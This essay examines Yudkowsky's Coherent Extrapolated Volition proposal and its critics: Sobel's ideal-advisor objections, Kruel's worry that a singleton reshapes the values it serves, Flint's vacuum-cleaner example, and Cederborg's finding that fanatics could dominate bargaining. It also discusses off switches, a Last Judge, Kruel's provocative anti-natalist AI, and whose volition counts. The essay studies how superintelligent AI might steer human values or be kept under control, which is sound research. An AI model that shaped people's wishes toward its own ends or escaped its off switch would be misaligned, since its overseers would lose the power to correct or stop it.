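Philosophers had met the film problem before Yudkowsky's paper. According to *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post from December 2012, in 1874 Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's good is what he would desire if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of his options. This works for someone about to drink bleach thinking it is water. It fails for someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times, because his fully informed self would already know them and have no desire to look them up. Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids the problem by asking what the fully informed person would want his actual self to want. Such theories, called ideal advisor theories, define a person's good by the advice of an idealised version of that person.

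CEV resembles ideal advisor theories but has a different purpose. An ideal advisor theory defines what is good for a person, so one clear counterexample can refute it. The 2012 post treats extrapolating one person's volition as a way for an AI to find out, accurately enough, what is good for them, and such a method can be useful despite some errors. It still has to produce usable advice, and in 1994 the philosopher David Sobel gave four reasons to doubt that an ideal advisor could do this.

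Sobel's first objection is that there are too many voices. A person's outlook changes over time, so the fully informed Fred of today may disagree with the fully informed Fred of ten years from now, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

The next two objections assume that you can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may spoil your judgement of another. The adviser would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life among so many others may be nothing like living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it, and that the process might drive the adviser mad.

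His last objection is that an adviser who has known perfection may see ordinary human life much as we would see our own life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

The 2012 post proposes a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of one person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and lets some of them vote and trade with one another. The conflicting versions can then reach a decision without anyone having to live every life and forget it. But no member will have lived all the lives under discussion, and if most of the possible lives end in madness, a randomly selected parliament could be mostly insane. A vote also doesn't show that the winning version has kept the original person's goals. One commenter worried that each member might argue for whatever life would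 make the person most like that member. The hunter's utilitarian descendants, for example, might argue for a life that would make the hunter a utilitarian.

A long comment on the post, evidently by Yudkowsky since its author calls himself "Eliezer", addresses this more directly. He imagines becoming a heroin addict who thinks heroin is a wonderful idea. He does not want an AI to treat that desire as a reason to give him heroin. He wants it to judge possible lives by the values he has now, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he may acquire later. By this standard, if Kruel's cooperator now values kindness and would be ashamed to lose it, the AI should count the effect of the game theory course as damage and leave it out.

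He also thinks that Sobel's fourth objection may come from a quirk of human psychology. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. The adviser sees ordinary life as a terrible loss because it compares that life with its own. These judgements are inconsistent, so an AI would have to convert them into a stable ranking of outcomes, and the adviser could then use an accurate model of how the actual person feels. Another commenter suggested that an adviser with a wonderful life would recommend raising the person to its level and would see no need for death. That answers Sobel's objection but would do little to reassure Kruel, because raising people to the adviser's level may be how they lose the goals they started with.

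### Changing beliefs without changing goals

A separate comment on the 2012 post, also apparently written by Yudkowsky, sketches how an extrapolation might begin. The AI builds a model that accurately predicts a person's decisions and separates the person's terminal values from their beliefs about the world. It then replaces those beliefs in the model with its own, more accurate ones and runs the model again. For someone who reaches for the bleach thinking it is water, the revised model keeps the desire for water but predicts that they would leave the bleach alone.

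If the AI could change what people believe without changing what they care about, Kruel's objection would have a simple answer. The AI could teach the cooperator all of game theory and keep w at 0.8, or tell the hunter about Obscureistan without letting an ethics course change how much he cares about strangers. Yudkowsky concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy and that extracting coherent advice from it is not simple. Kruel's examples suggest one reason. If what people care about depends partly on what they believe, as it seems to when they care less about a partner they expect to cheat, there may be no clean way to separate the two in the model.

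A clean separation could also leave moral errors uncorrected. A slave-owner with perfect factual knowledge and unchanged values might go on owning slaves, and Yudkowsky designed CEV partly so that people could outgrow such errors. He therefore wants the model to run for longer, learn about itself and perhaps choose some changes to itself. Its values can then change, and the AI has to decide which changes count as growing wiser.

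Alex Flint pressed this point on the Alignment Forum in 2022 with the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers have completely separated its goal, its map of the house and its planning method, which should make it ideal for extrapolation. With a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better planner, it would clean every floor on the planet, but however long it ran, it would never gain a broader view of its own goal. Flint thinks that people can become wiser in a way that both serves and reshapes their goals, and asks what about people makes this possible. He therefore accepts much of what Kruel observed, but sees in it the capacity that an extrapolation ought to develop.

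Flint's other three thought experiments concern how an AI could capture that capacity. Flint first asks why an AI should act on what a wiser person would desire if it should not act on what they would dream about. Second, a model that records only how often one word follows another in someone's tweets clearly contains too little of the person to mature, but nobody can say how much detail would be enough. Third, if believers in astrology built a simulated world in which the planets govern people's lives, a person who matured there would come to believe in astrology. Flint concludes that CEV needs a theory of what in a person can become wise. Asking a future AI to work out the details does not supply that theory, Flint argues, because the programmers must still tell the AI what to look for.

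One commenter replied that it would be better to look for processes of change that people themselves consider good, in the ordinary sense of the word. The hunter might approve of travel and honest argument as ways of changing his mind, but not heroin and flattery. Flint answered that someone would still have to choose and justify the starting point and the rules of the process. The hunter's approval could help with the rules, but he would be judging methods of education before he had received any. He might approve of a course in ethics without foreseeing that it would lead him to go to Obscureistan.

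## Whether the result would reflect people or the machine and its makers

Letting people choose how to change their minds, as Flint's commenter suggested, works only if they can choose freely. Kruel doubts that they could with a superintelligence in charge. He writes that a singleton acts as an attractor. It changes the people whose wishes it serves, and their changed wishes then guide it, so it ends up serving an artificial set of values derived from abstract reasoning about rational conduct.

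Kruel conflates two worries here. The first is that a running AI would change what real people want by curing their diseases, answering their questions, and arranging the world their children grow up in. The second is that the extrapolation procedure would distort the AI's estimate of what people would want, even before the AI had changed anyone's life, perhaps by teaching the simulated people too much game theory. Computing everyone's volition once, before the AI acts, would prevent the first problem but not the second.

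To illustrate how the feedback could work, suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of people want to discover things for themselves and the rest would rather be told. The AI follows the majority, and in each generation another 15% of the population comes to prefer whichever arrangement they grew up with. The AI withholds its answers, and the share who want to discover things for themselves rises from 55% to 70%, 85% and then 100%. If the share had started at 45%, the AI would have given out answers, and the share would have fallen to 30%, 15% and then zero. Everyone ends up satisfied in both cases, so their satisfaction is not evidence that the AI chose well. CEV would not act on a narrow majority, but an AI that leaves the question open must still either answer or not answer when someone asks it something.

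Yudkowsky saw a version of this problem in 2004. He wanted CEV to look ahead for things people would come to regret, but its output would be one of the main influences on that future. In the example, a prediction that people will be glad to have the answers would come true if the AI acted on it, and so would the opposite prediction. He wrote that he was "still pondering the order-of-evaluation problem" of how to keep this from becoming an infinite recursion.

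Arbital rejects the simplest approach, in which the AI predicts what civilisation will think in a thousand years, because the AI would influence that opinion. Predicting a future in which the AI does nothing is no better, since people might by then have accidentally put themselves into a state of constant bliss while modifying their own brains. The extrapolation should instead follow specified kinds of improvement, such as learning facts or considering more arguments. This prevents the AI from shaping the wishes it extrapolates from, as long as it doesn't consult people again after it has started to change them. But if it never consults them again, later generations will live under the extrapolated wishes of their ancestors.

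### An AI that could answer any question

Kruel gave his most concrete example of the feedback in the comments on his post. He argued that if an AI could work out anything humanity wanted to know, discovery would lose much of its value. Praising someone for working out how general intelligence works would be absurd if a machine already had the answer, and a Nobel prize in economics would mean less than it used to. People could agree not to ask the AI, but then their ignorance would be "an artificially created barrier".

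Several commenters thought the AI could limit its help. It might stop taking requests, or refuse to solve one problem until people had solved another themselves. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that an AI built on CEV might rearrange things slightly and then disappear. Others did not mind artificial problems, since people already enjoy sport, games and art, and would still face the challenge of dealing with one another.

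Kruel replied that the oracle's existence was the problem, whether or not anyone used it. He said the only solutions were for the AI to turn itself off or for people to become superintelligent themselves instead of building a singleton. A commenter called this a false choice, because children born under CEV could grow up to be as intelligent as the AI and perhaps help the adults do the same.

The most direct reply was that CEV would take this preference for real problems into account like any other. If having an oracle around were a serious problem for people, a system able and willing to solve human problems would make sure there was no oracle. But another commenter, who sympathised with Kruel, pointed out that the loss may come earlier. Once humanity can build such a machine, it has in a sense chosen to keep any problem it leaves unsolved, even if nobody builds the machine. CEV might therefore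 consider the preference too late to satisfy it.

That point weakens Kruel's argument as an objection to CEV in particular, because any superintelligence, or even the ability to build one, would have the same effect. It's also unclear how many people share his preference. Chess players kept playing after computers overtook them, although nobody plays chess to discover something no one knows. Scientists who care about being first could lose something real, and an AI that withheld its answers would only partly make up for it.

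### A temporary arrangement

Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, a starting procedure for finding out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a legislature or a constitution. He also discussed CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a breathing space in which humanity could grow up. The AI would choose background rules, comparable to the present rule that people age and die, and would not try to perfect the details of anyone's life. The rules should be few enough to learn and clear enough for people to predict what will happen. As people's decisions came closer to their volitions, they could take over by voting directly.

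Yudkowsky also thought the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning. If people got used to consulting their extrapolated volition, they might one day ask it a moral question and learn that their only way of answering such questions was to ask it. This would be the extreme case of Kruel's feedback loop, in which the AI has nothing human left to extrapolate. Yudkowsky wanted people to invent their own philosophies, and said he would feel no obligation to change his mind because CEV disagreed with him.

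An AI that kept quiet, gave only emergency help and set a few stable rules would influence people much less than the singleton Kruel describes. It would still influence them a great deal, since abolishing death would change what people want from marriage, work and children. CEV doesn't guarantee this restraint, however. Yudkowsky left the background rules out of the initial dynamic because they were his guesses about what people would choose and might be hard to remove later. If the extrapolation showed that people would choose a more intrusive arrangement, CEV would provide it.

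### The starting point and the off switch

Programmers have to write the first definition of volition before the AI can work out a better one, and Yudkowsky admitted that this gives them a large influence. Different reasonable starting definitions might all lead to the same final one, or to several, each of which meets its own standards. The AI could survey the possibilities to see whether one obviously stands out. If several were acceptable, Yudkowsky was content with any that led to a good place to live. He pointed out that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also change the course of history.

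The comparison with the bird is only partly reassuring, because a programmer, unlike a bird, might guess where a definition leads and prefer it for that reason. Yudkowsky's safeguard is a rule about the programmers' conduct: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may call off the project until the AI is irrevocably in motion. They may also appoint a Last Judge, who can only approve or stop the predicted outcome, though Yudkowsky was not sure one would be necessary.

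If the team can use an off switch repeatedly, it can steer the result by rejecting outcomes until it gets one it likes. Choosing among three equally likely outcomes gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and thought a team that needed more was incompetent.

The judge's task is also difficult. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to this. A judge could therefore veto a better world out of shock. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who look at the outcome may reject it for having too few glorious deaths in battle, but if they refuse to look, a bug may turn their world into paperclips.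 Looking could also be dangerous if the simulated future contained something that took over the viewer's mind.

Thomas Cederborg's *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* (2023) adds that having a judge does not make finding the right goal less urgent. Cederborg thinks nobody can reliably distinguish a good goal from one that would lead to something far worse than extinction. If so, the judge may not be able to tell them apart either.

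### Kruel's anti-natalist AI

The programmers' largest influence is the decision to build CEV at all. In March 2012, Kruel suggested a very different goal in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the first post in a LessWrong series on strategy. He proposed that people seriously consider an AI that would turn the universe into "an inanimate state devoid of suffering". He argued that an attempt at friendly AI would probably fail and, if it nearly succeeded, might keep people alive in horrible conditions, whereas destroying everything is a simpler goal with fewer ways to go wrong.

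Wei Dai replied that it could still go wrong in many ways. The machine might fight a war with aliens or build other AIs capable of suffering, or someone might steal its code to make a sadistic AI. Preventing all this would require solving many of the same problems as friendly AI. Dai thought it was too early to settle on CEV or any other plan, and preferred an organisation that was not committed to one.

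The exchange is poor evidence of what Kruel believed. He presented the proposal as a consequence of the Singularity Institute's assumptions, which he did not share, and said he would denounce himself if he seriously considered it. He also admitted he sometimes took positions just to see how people would react.

He also asked in that discussion whether he could trust a few people with the power to shape the whole universe, and this question is harder to dismiss. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, answered, "Hell no. This is an open problem." Vladimir Nesov suggested that the AI itself could judge whether it ought to run, if it could do so more reliably than its programmers. Another commenter, steven0461, asked whether programmers who had botched the AI would probably have botched that ability too. Yudkowsky's general rule was to trust no part of the system until you have seen it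 work better than you do. That rule is sensible but hard to apply to a system nobody can safely test at full power.

### Whose volition counts

Kruel's post does not discuss whose volitions the AI should extrapolate. The question still matters to his objection, because choosing whose volitions to include is one of the easiest ways for the makers to influence the result.

Yudkowsky argues for including everyone by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are building the AI, and that they are competent and sincerely afraid of making a terrible mistake. To guard against errors they can't see, they ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so they need advice that he would accept and that would also correct his errors. The best they can do is tell him to extrapolate everyone's volition. Yudkowsky follows this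 advice himself, and adds that including everyone gives people less reason to fight over the AI.

He also argued against giving each person a separate AI that served only that person's volition. A collective procedure could later split into individual ones, but these could not change the rules they all shared, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent.

For similar reasons, Arbital limits the group to people now alive. If everyone would, on reflection, want animals or the dead included, the AI can include them later. But if the programmers put animals in at the start, they may be stuck with whatever the animals' extrapolated volitions turn out to be. Arbital concedes that this argument could also justify extrapolating only the people who pay for the project. The main reasons against doing that are fairness and the risk that living people who were left out could object or withdraw their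 support.

Including everyone could turn out badly if most people are selfish even after extrapolation. In Yudkowsky's example, 80% of the population do not care about fairness and might vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, or to exclude the other 20% from the procedure. He called this "a real possibility". In 2004 he refused to add rules against it, because programmers who adjust CEV until it gives the right answer might as well choose the answer themselves.

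Arbital later proposes a compromise in which the AI first extrapolates everyone, then only the project's contributors, who can accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. Leaving those parts out is fair in a way, since people who would have excluded everyone else have little basis for complaint. The compromise also gives the makers a kind of veto that nobody else has, although their extrapolated selves would use it.

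*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, published anonymously in October 2011, went much further and proposed extrapolating only a small group, such as Nobel prize winners other than Peace laureates. The author argued that scanning seven billion brains might be impossibly expensive, that many people would refuse, and that a delay would give careless programmers more time to build something worse. A small group of similar people would also have less spread and muddle. The author considered disenfranchisement trivial compared with the amount of happiness and suffering at stake, and added that the procedure might later include everyone.

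A commenter answered that Nobel laureates differ from other people mainly in being cleverer, and CEV already asks what people would want if they were cleverer. There is little reason to think that great scientists are unusually kind. The author also admitted that a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology. The practical argument is stronger, but it supports another commenter's suggestion of a random sample equally well. A random sample would avoid most of the scanning without letting the programmers choose whom to include, but it would not solve the 80/20 problem. If 80% of humanity were selfish, about 800 of a random thousand people would be selfish, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 13.

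### A small group of fanatics

A tiny minority could also be a danger, not just a selfish majority. Cederborg showed in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) that such a minority could dominate a version of the proposal that Arbital had described since 2016. In that version, each person has a delegate in a simulated parliament. The delegates bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that even one vote for an outcome would have some chance of bringing it about. The lottery never takes place, but bargaining as if it will is meant to make delegates take minorities seriously.

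Suppose that 1% of people are fanatics who want everyone else to suffer in hell, that the other 99% all want the same heaven, and that an ordinary person values heaven at +1 and hell at −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to that person. Her delegate would do slightly better by accepting an outcome worth 0, in which the fanatics get everything in return for leaving her unharmed. If the AI can devise a hell worth −10,000, the lottery is worth 0.99 − 100 = −99.01, and the delegate should agree to a guaranteed punishment worth −99. The fanatics would also agree if they prefer a guaranteed punishment to a 1% chance of the worst one. The delegates could therefore agree to an almost arbitrarily terrible punishment, provided the AI can devise something much worse.

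Yudkowsky accepted the criticism in a note added to the Arbital page in 2023. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg attacked one possible version of CEV. In a version with the easy veto that Yudkowsky described and then made optional in 2004, everyone else's strong opposition would have blocked the fanatics. But the flaw had been on the page for about seven years, which is a good reason to doubt that programmers would notice every such flaw in time.

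Cederborg thinks the underlying problem is that individuals have no real say over which preferences about them the AI adopts. Cederborg would have the AI ignore a preference about a person unless it shows concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of the AI taking it into account. This removes the threat of hell, so the fanatics have nothing to bargain with. But the rule depends heavily on what counts as concern for someone's well-being, since people have often harmed others supposedly for the victims' own good. Cederborg concludes that an AI with this rule no longer just does what a group wants, and that people should not launch any AI that does.

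### One dictator's volition

Others doubt that extrapolated people would be so cruel. In the April 2026 LessWrong post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka argued that rulers like Putin do many terrible things because they would otherwise lose power, and that an extrapolated Putin would not need to rig elections or dispose of disloyal generals. Habryka added that Putin has friends and people he loves, and probably shares most people's sense of beauty. Kruel argued that people have no true values because circumstances shape what they value. Habryka draws a more hopeful conclusion from much the same idea, which is that removing the circumstances that made someone ruthless may also remove much of the ruthlessness.

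Habryka also doubts that a vengeful ruler would fill the universe with suffering. Someone who hates Bob might torture Bob for eternity, which would be horrible, but creating trillions of copies of Bob to torture takes an unusual kind of fanaticism. A ruler who wanted meat would not need conscious cows, because the most efficient process would grow muscle and fat without a mind. But Habryka is comparing Putin's CEV only with an empty universe or one run on inhuman values, and would rather have broad representation.

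Critics replied in the comments that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, so an efficient process would not remove the victim's suffering. A zealot who believes in hell because God wills it might stop wanting hell after losing his faith, but he might also have come to think that a just world needs one. Someone selfish might keep a small court to terrorise and use the rest of the universe's resources to prolong his own life, leaving no vast happy civilisation to outweigh the cruelty. Another critic worried more that Putin would not reflect well at all. Habryka was over 90% confident about Putin in particular, but the argument rests on guesses about human psychology that nobody has been able to test.

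Even if Habryka is right, it would still matter whom the AI extrapolates. Habryka warns against handing the future to whoever builds a superintelligence first, because that would reward people for racing and endangering everyone else. Yudkowsky's argument about giving people less reason to fight does not depend on whether dictators would become kind.
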